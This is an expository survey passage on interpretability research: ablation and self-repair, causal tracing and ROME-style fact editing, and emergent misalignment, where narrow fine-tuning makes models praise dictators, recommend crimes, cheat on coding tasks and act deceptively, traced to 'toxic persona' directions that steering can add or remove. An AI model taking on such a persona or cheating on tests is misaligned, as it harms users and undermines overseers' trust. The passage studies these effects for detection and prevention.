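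They then restricted DAS by excluding the main directions of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, the search still succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes was suspect. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine signal can extend well beyond a few directions.

In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task were suspect with one main direction excluded, and 47 of 155 with four excluded, or about 30% in each case. On pronouns, the share was 12–14%. All the suspect cases came from interventions at the final token, where full patches and differences in means had produced none. The interventions had driven normally active neurons out of range. The patched activations were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural ones as those from full patches, so distance would have been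 a useful warning in this case.

The low figure is reassuring about the methods researchers use most, at least for simple choices between two words. The high figure comes from a search that Liu and Chen deliberately kept away from the most obvious signal. Researchers sometimes do something similar to show that a model stores the same information in several places, and they should be wary of counting a successful intervention as evidence that it does. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because nobody knows which route an unmodified model uses.

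The test behind the low figure also misses most false successes in which every neuron stays within its normal range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80–94% of those in which individual neurons left their range. The test would therefore have flagged very few successes in the unmodified models even if all of them had worked through an unnatural combination of individually normal values. The test also ignores pathways through attention heads and covers MLP neurons only at the final token.

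### When removing a part changes little

Conversely, ablation can make a component look unused when the model normally uses it. Later components may compensate for its removal, which researchers call self-repair, so the output barely changes.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of each layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let all later layers respond.

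For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation may also deprive later layers of something they need. When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the loss. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, they accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

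Ablating a component can leave a model's output unchanged for two different reasons. A later component may normally cancel whatever the ablated one writes. Alternatively, the ablated component may normally produce the answer, with a backup that takes over only when it is missing. McGrath and colleagues found signs of both. Distinguishing them requires examining what the later components do, because the output is the same in both cases.

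Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads, across several families of models and on ordinary text. They measure it as

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

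Some of this has nothing to do with backup components. Before computing its final scores, a model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. With S as the factor before ablation and S′ as the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda show that, if nothing else responds,

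change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word has a score of 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for its removal. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to such changes in scale, but warn that the figure is rough. Setting a head's output to zero can distort the scale more than replacing it with output from another text, so how important a head seems depends partly on how researchers ablate it.

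Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the score falls by only 0.3. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this kind of cancellation explains it. They claim that a later unit responds linearly to changes in the head's output, with a slope that is set before any ablation. In four models, 68 of the 81 later directions they examined on a factual task followed this rule. So did seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name task, and all seven worked by cancellation. If they are right, apparent repair is a later component responding as usual when there is less to cancel. Their tasks are narrower than the ordinary text that Rushing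 and Nanda used, where responses were much noisier.

Self-repair makes the necessity score of Barez and colleagues hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and still refuses 80 after researchers ablate one component. That component's necessity score is only 0.11, even if it produces most refusals when present. Rushing and Nanda think this is only a limited problem for finding circuits, because repair is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. The risk is greater for borderline components, which researchers may wrongly leave out.

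Self-repair also bears on the dispute over GPT-2's MLP. Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, but the model might still have been using it, since later heads might have compensated. Makelov and colleagues had more direct evidence. They measured what the MLP writes along the direction that the name-copying heads respond to. Normally, this output differed only slightly between the two orders of names. After the patch, the difference was large and had the opposite sign.

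## Editing facts where causal tracing did not locate them

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer to a factual question, whereas a patch or a steering vector works only while someone applies it. In 2022, researchers identified where a model seemed to store facts, edited the weights there, and took their success as evidence that they had found the right location. A year later, another team found that editing weights elsewhere in the model worked about as well.

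### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model should continue with "Seattle". The researchers run the model three times:

1. They give it the normal prompt and store every activation.
2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
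3. They add the same noise but restore one activation to its value from the normal run.

The tracing effect of that activation is

P(Seattle, with noise and the activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Suppose the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.4. The tracing effect is then 0.4.

Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers respond to the subject by adding stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later copies this information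 to the end of the prompt.

They tested this idea with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one MLP. This matrix, W, converts the activity of the MLP's hidden neurons, called a key, into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME records the key k\* at the last token of "Space Needle", averaged over 50 different openings. It then searches for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces this vector:

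W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ

The vector u depends on k\* and on how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its scale makes u·k\* equal to 1. For any key k, the MLP's output therefore changes by

W′k − Wk = (u·k)(v\* − Wk\*)

For the Space Needle, u·k is 1 and the output becomes v\*. If another Seattle landmark has a key with u·k = 0.1, its output receives a tenth of that change. A good edit keeps u·k near 1 for the Space Needle however the question is worded, and near 0 for other subjects.

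Meng and colleagues scored both properties on a dataset of false facts. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds the new answer more probable than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts. The neighborhood score covers similar subjects for which the old answer is true, and is the share of prompts on which the model still prefers it. These are the results for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters:

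| | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning also changed the answers for nearly all similar subjects, while ROME mostly changed only the targeted fact. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine.

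"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the editing method ROME at every layer and token. On average, edits generalized best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, where causal tracing effects were also largest. The paper concluded that the researchers probably had an accurate understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

### Edits at other layers

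Causal tracing can match editing results on average even if it is no guide to individual facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing put many of GPT-J's facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Some facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME could change them by editing layer 6.

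They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine of its 28 layers. Their main measure was how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability p the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers. It should have been positive if the tracing effect showed where to edit a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

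These last figures overstate the case somewhat, because ROME nearly always succeeded except at the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods, among them MEMIT and fine-tuning, and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is almost the same task as causal tracing.

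Successful edits at several middle layers fit Meng and colleagues' original conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. But edits also worked at layers 1 and 25, so a successful edit at a layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### Overwriting an answer

The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can outweigh a stored fact without removing it. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 6 to Seattle's lead over Paris, and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to Paris's score. The model now answers "Paris", although the later layers still contribute 6 points in Seattle's favor. ROME can make such an edit because its search for v\* accepts any vector that produces the new answer, whether or not that vector resembles what the model would have written if it had learned the fact in training.

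Hase and colleagues suggest this kind of overwriting as an explanation. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. But they note that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so we would expect the place where information enters the residual stream to matter.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed how easily an edit can seem to confirm where a model represents a concept. They repeated an earlier experiment that made a 7-billion-parameter model more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. These were the heads whose activations best allowed a classifier to tell true answers from false ones. Steering them worked much better than steering 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads represent truthfulness.

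However, the steering vectors came from the same activations that had been used to choose the heads, so they may have been poor vectors for the other heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best intervention they could find for each set. With these interventions, the random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as an intervention trained without restricting it to particular heads. Of 24 heads picked at random, 5 worked equally well on their own. The experiment concerns truthfulness rather than individual facts, and a trained intervention is more flexible than a fixed vector. It still shows that comparing a chosen location with random ones is not a fair test if the intervention suits the chosen location better.

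These results need not invalidate causal tracing. Hase and colleagues say that tracing and editing address different questions. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact while the model recalls it, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. Tracing also helped to show that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME does work best there on average. But if the two questions are different, ROME's success no longer supports the claim about where facts are stored, and tracing is the only evidence left for it.

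### Editing the lookup

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the problem is how researchers choose where to edit. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, whereas Guo and colleagues started from an account of how models recall which sport an athlete plays. In this account, some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the representation of the athlete's name, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. If that is right, editing the lookup should change the answer however the question is asked, while editing the extraction should change it only for some ways of asking.

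To find the lookup, they trained classifiers to read the sport from each layer's activations and picked the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give 16 or 64 athletes a new sport, and for comparison fine-tuned an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing. They ran the experiment on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, the models with an edited lookup gave the new sport more often than any others, by a margin of over 40%. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so any recovery of the old facts about the second half suggests that the edit had hidden those facts instead of removing them. Models edited at the locations causal tracing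 identified recovered up to 63% of the old facts, compared with about 20% for models with an edited lookup.

This is a useful and successful prediction from a mechanism. But the advantage was small when the researchers changed the sport of every player of one sport, and the relearning test was informative for only one of their tasks. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from models, is also divided. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes experiments in which updating randomly selected regions removed knowledge equally well. Such results depend on how researchers measure removal, and *LACUNA* (2026) cites findings that current measures miss knowledge that can return. It also warns against checking one method of locating knowledge against another, since both could be wrong even if they agree, and offers a testbed in which researchers know which parameters encode the knowledge.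 *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as one factor in choosing which parameters to update.

### What should follow from an edited fact

If an edit changes a fact stored in a model, the model's answers to related questions should change too. Meng and colleagues noted that ROME edits a fact in only one direction. For example, an edit that changes the model's answer about the Space Needle's location does not change its answer about which landmark Seattle is known for.

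The RippleEdits benchmark tests several kinds of consequences of an edit. One is logical generalization, which *PropMEND* (2025) describes as facts that follow from the relation itself. For example, if an edit gives a person a new brother, he also becomes a brother to that person's siblings. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME designed to leave other facts unchanged, scored 100% when a question used another name for the subject but only 21% on logical generalization, where MEMIT scored 19%.

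Two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, show more clearly what goes wrong. For example, answering "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" requires knowing which building is tallest and where it is. An edit can change either fact. If it makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, the answer should be France. If it places the Burj Khalifa in Spain, the answer should be Spain. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ROME to make both kinds of edit in GPT-J and asked for an answer without written reasoning.

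| Layers edited | Correct after editing the building | Correct after editing the country |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| Six layers from 5 to 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

After edits to the first fact at layer 5, the model answered 92.5% of reworded questions about that fact correctly, so most of the two-hop failures were not failures to recall it. The choice of layer also matters, because the model has to identify the building before it can look up the country. An edit to the building should therefore work best at an early layer, and an edit to the country at a late one. The middle column is weak evidence for this, since late edits also failed on simple reworded questions. The last column is better evidence, because two-hop accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.0% between layers 5 and 20 even though direct recall of the edited fact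 fell from 79.7% to 28.1%.

The 39.8% in the last row is less encouraging than it looks. With six copies of an edit, the neighborhood score fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, so the model was giving the new answer to many questions that the edit should not have affected. Since "Spain" is the right answer to the two-hop question, a model that outputs "Spain" too readily will often get that question right.

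Edits do not cause every multi-hop failure. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) finds that multi-hop accuracy is also much lower than edit success when the new fact is given in the prompt instead. We therefore need to know how well the model combines facts it learned in training. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 51–54% of a set of two-hop questions correctly from their own knowledge. After fine-tuning replaced the first fact in each question, they stated the new fact almost every time but answered only 30% of the two-hop questions correctly.

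Shi traced the difference to the form in which fine-tuning writes a fact. Suppose a model learns that a woman is now a citizen of Japan and is then asked for the head of state of "the country she is a citizen of". The model has to represent that phrase as Japan by the middle layers, where it starts looking up the head of state. Fine-tuning did not move the activation at the end of the phrase closer to the model's usual representation of the new country. When Shi replaced that activation with the one for the new country's name in a neutral sentence, accuracy in one model rose from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on the editing method. Inserting the activation for the old country or an unrelated one did not help.

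This account led to a better edit. Shi added a term to the training loss that pulls the activation for the phrase towards the model's own representation of Japan. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, higher than for facts the models had learned in training. Pulling the activation towards the direction that makes the model output "Japan" gave 22–23%. A popular alternative, training on practice questions that use the new fact, gave 27–34%. The competing accounts predicted different results, and this one correctly predicted which edit would work.

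*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) likewise attributes ROME's failures to editing the place where a model stores a fact without changing how the fact reaches later steps. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 61.5% on single facts and 12.5% on multi-hop questions. A circuit-based editing method narrowed the gap from 49 percentage points to about 25.

ROME's approach of writing to the early MLPs at the subject's name seems to change something that later computation uses. In Shi's tests, models edited with AlphaEdit, which takes the same approach, answered 46–53% of the two-hop questions correctly, far more than fine-tuned models did. AlphaEdit also preserved 93–99% of the other facts tested, while Shi's own method preserved only 46–66% of the facts about other subjects with the same relation.

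But after editing with AlphaEdit, models correctly answered only 2–12% of questions that identify the edited subject by another fact, such as calling the Burj Khalifa "the tallest building in the world". On the same kind of question in RippleEdits, AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the method introduced in *SUIT* all scored zero. ROME's formula suggests that this happens because the edit takes effect only when the MLP receives a key similar to the one for "Burj Khalifa", and the name never appears in the question. The model must find the building's country in some other way, probably in later layers, and the edit leaves that route unchanged. Meng and colleagues' account may therefore be roughly right about how a model recalls a fact when a prompt names the subject, but it does not fully explain how the model stores the fact. To complete it, researchers would have to find the later lookup and show that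 editing it corrects the answers to indirect questions without making the model give the new answer to unrelated ones.

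## Broad misalignment after narrow training, traced to shared directions

A model often fails to apply an edited fact to related questions. Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can have the opposite problem and change the model's answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

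Researchers who wanted to detect and prevent broad misalignment found directions in activation space that control it, then used those directions to study why narrow training has broad effects. This is the strongest candidate for work on a practical problem that produced general knowledge about models. Neel Nanda, who defends the pragmatic view of interpretability, co-wrote two of the main papers.

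### One direction in several models

The insecure code came with no comment on its flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so learning to write bad code was not enough to cause it. Without that framing, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected to show the effect, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

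Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, using three datasets that cause it more reliably: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations for extreme sports. They computed difference-in-means directions from misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating the direction from one fine-tuned model also suppressed misalignment in models trained on other datasets. Cosine similarities between the directions from different models were mostly above 0.8, as Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

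The fine-tuned models all started from the same weights, which is why a direction found in one could work in another. The result was still a discovery, because the direction controlled behavior that fine-tuning on a different dataset had caused.

### Villains and sarcasm in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect extends well beyond insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and every dataset made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini.

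They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They picked the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most on 44 test questions, steered the model with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features were most active on sarcasm.

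Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during its original training on text. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that imitation. The model also takes on the character's other traits and begins recommending crimes.

This account is about what happens during training, so it goes well beyond the claim that steering can control the model's behavior. The steering results alone are weak evidence for it, because Wang and colleagues chose the features by steering. Some better evidence comes from o3-mini's reasoning, written without any steering. Models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy persona", more often than models rewarded for right ones.

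### Forecasts from training data

Chen and colleagues (2025) computed directions for character traits without using a misaligned model. They had a model answer questions with instructions to show a trait, such as evil, and with instructions to avoid it. They called the difference between the average activations in the two cases a persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language.

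They used these vectors to forecast the effect of a dataset before training on it. With v as a persona vector of length one, the measure is

projection difference = average of (activation on the dataset's answer − activation on the model's own answer) · v

A large positive projection difference means the answers in the dataset show more of the trait than the model's own answers would. Chen and colleagues tested evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts in a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Traits tended to appear more strongly after fine-tuning when the projection difference was larger. The distance that fine-tuning moved the activations along each vector also correlated with the strength of the trait, at 0.76 to 0.97.

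However, the vector for a different trait gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. Much of the success therefore came from something the traits shared, perhaps just how bad the training data was. The shift also can't forecast the effects of training, because researchers can measure it only afterward, when they could test the model's behavior directly.

Wang and colleagues found a possible early warning of misalignment by training models on different mixes of good and bad examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of health advice or 75% of code was bad, but the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% was. At 5%, the models still scored zero for misalignment, so the feature's increased activity might reflect a real change that the test questions missed, or it might be a false alarm. Another experiment favors the first explanation. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored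 zero on these questions while the feature was more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

The persona account implies that the relevant structure exists before anyone fine-tunes the model. Nadaf tested this by having the unmodified Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activation gave a subspace, a small set of directions, for each of four fields. These subspaces overlapped more than 600 times as much as random ones would, and most of what they shared lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

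Nadaf fixed the persona subspace in advance and then removed it from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model at increasing strength raised misalignment steadily from 0% to 45.4%, with at least 98% of the answers still coherent.

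This is a riskier prediction than most steering experiments test, because Nadaf had not used any misaligned model to find the subspace. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the harmful advice in the training data, and its score for giving such advice fell from 0.90 to zero. It is not surprising that a model that never learns to give reckless advice in one field doesn't become reckless in others. Nadaf acknowledges this problem. When the subspace was removed only after fine-tuning, about 36% of the misalignment disappeared, so the finished model's misalignment may also depend on something outside the subspace.

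Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, ran a similar experiment in which the narrow skill survived. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while ablating a single persona direction, then tested it without the ablation. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction gave 4.4%. Among the model's coherent code answers, 8.0% were still insecure, compared with 10.4% for the random direction. They ran each version only once and took the direction from models that were already misaligned, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the structure existed before fine-tuning.

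Other studies examine where these shared directions come from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that persona vectors form early in the pretraining of an OLMo-3 model, and that these early vectors still steer the finished chat model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text associated with the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

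### How much the persona account compresses

The persona account covers a lot of behavior in a few words. It connects training on insecure code, training on bad medical advice and rewarding wrong answers, and suggests what kind of answers to expect on unrelated questions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the change in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The account is short partly because readers already know about fictional villains, and we should count that knowledge as background when we measure the explanation's length.

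A single persona can't describe the differences between the models. Those trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts but didn't increase factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's mix of bad behavior. One could describe each model as a mixture of ten features, but that description would need more numbers and explain less.

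The account also doesn't specify which questions a model will answer badly, but Li and colleagues found a simple rule. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts. The closer a test prompt's activations were to the training average, the more malicious the model's answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the rule works, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best.

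They consider this evidence against the persona account. When they prompted four models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. So a fine-tuned model does not behave like one playing a villain on request. But an instruction to act evil applies everywhere, whereas fine-tuning could make the model act evil mainly on prompts similar to the training data. Distance from the training data might then predict where the persona appears, and the persona might predict what the answers are like.

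### Where the shared direction fails

Soligo and colleagues' datasets all consist of people asking for advice and receiving bad advice. Li and colleagues tested whether the directions remain similar when the format changes. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04.

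The researchers also rewrote some datasets in another format without changing the content. In a Qwen model, the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a chat dataset about unpopular tastes in art and music, but only 0.46 with the direction from the same medical advice written as code. The shared direction therefore depends considerably on the form of the conversation. Changing the format also cut misalignment by about half on average.

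Different vectors can have the same effect, so low cosine similarity between two models' vectors does not prove that the models work differently. Ablation is a better test of whether they do. The table shows what happened when researchers took models trained on bad medical advice and ablated either each model's own direction or one derived from training on insecure code.

| Model | Before ablation | Own direction ablated | Insecure-code direction ablated |
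|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B (Li and colleagues) | 4.48% | 1.30% | 15.28% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4% | 9.8% | No reduction |

The increase in Olmo is especially hard to reconcile with a single general misalignment direction. Perhaps the direction from insecure code also includes something that restrains a model trained on medical advice.

Drake and Eberstadt suspected that ordinary cosines exaggerate how much the directions share. Activations vary far more along some dimensions than others, and two unrelated directions can look similar because both lie partly along those dimensions. They rescaled the activation space so that activations vary about equally in every direction. The cosine between the directions from financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest remaining cosine was 0.27, between the directions from medical advice and insecure code, while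 repeated training runs on insecure code gave directions with cosines of 0.75 to 0.84. These results make a partly shared set of directions more plausible than a single shared direction.

The vectors differ between models, but evidence from four open models supports the same broad persona account of what fine-tuning changes in each. Vetter and colleagues repeated the search for features in these models and again found that fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and the personas that people use in jailbreaks, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

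### Why training finds the general solution

A model could, in principle, learn to give bad medical advice and stay the same otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found such a solution by penalizing changes in the model's answers on other topics:

total loss = loss on the bad advice + λ × change in answers on other topics

The narrow solution worked, but the general one reached a lower loss on the bad advice for the same size of weight change. It was also more stable when the researchers changed the weights slightly. Ordinary training doesn't penalize changes in the model's behavior on other topics, so it tends towards the general solution.

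Some later work supports this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset. None produced a model with better broad alignment and a similar or lower training loss.

If we know the persona direction, we can predict that adding it will cause misalignment and removing it will reduce misalignment. An explanation of training should also predict what happens when researchers change the projection on that direction during training. Suppose that training lowers the loss by raising the projection to 5. If researchers subtract 3 throughout training, the model has to produce 8. When they stop subtracting, the projection rises to 8 and the model becomes more misaligned. If they add 3 during training instead, the model needs to produce only 2, so the projection falls to 2 when they stop.

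Steering a model during fine-tuning can either prevent or strengthen the trait it would otherwise learn. Chen and colleagues prevented models from acquiring a trait by adding its persona vector during fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction while they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs, whereas subtracting random vectors of the same length gave 16–19%. Someone who knew only that the direction causes misalignment would probably have expected subtracting it to reduce misaligned answers. Ablating the direction during training does not push the model to compensate in the same way, because the projection onto the direction stays at zero whatever the model produces.

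Drake and Eberstadt also studied how the fine-tuning method affects the result. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to each matrix. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, a rank-1 addition has 10,240 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts all 26 million. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with additions of different ranks. The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity between the overall change in activations and the persona direction.

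| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Their explanation is that a small update has to reuse the persona already in the model, while a larger one can build a separate way to write insecure code. This goes beyond identifying the direction, since it explains why the same data sometimes activates the persona and sometimes doesn't.

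The explanation has exceptions. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen models showed no similar pattern with insecure code. GPT-4o becomes misaligned even after full fine-tuning on insecure code. To cover these cases, Drake and Eberstadt add a second variable, the distance between what a dataset teaches and broad misalignment. They acknowledge that their geometric measure of this distance discriminates only weakly and that they cannot measure the distance in GPT-4o. If one can assume whatever distance fits each exception, the explanation is easy to vary.

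They did better with a measure based on the training loss. After full fine-tuning on each of four datasets, they measured how quickly the loss changed when they moved the activations along the persona direction. They compared this slope with how explicitly harmful the training answers were.

| Dataset | Explicit harm (0–100) | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1% |
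| Extreme sports | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7% |

Ranking the four datasets by slope gives the right order, while ranking them by explicit harm does not. But a random ranking of four items is right one time in 24, and Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope in models they had already trained. The slope would be more useful as a forecast if they could measure it before training.

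### Failed replications and rival accounts

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced broad misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models after training on insecure code, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one training run but not in another. Whether a model has personas and a direction does not predict whether it will show the effect, since smaller models have both.

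Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In the last copy saved before broad misalignment appeared, the models had on average learned 93% of the insecure coding task. This is difficult to explain if the general solution is simply easier to learn, because it should then appear first. Soligo and colleagues' findings about efficiency and stability still allow the narrow solution to come first. A model might learn the task narrowly and later drift towards a general solution that needs smaller weights, somewhat as the addition network memorized its examples before it learned to add using rotations. After training on medical advice, though, misalignment appeared early, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not separate it from learning the task.

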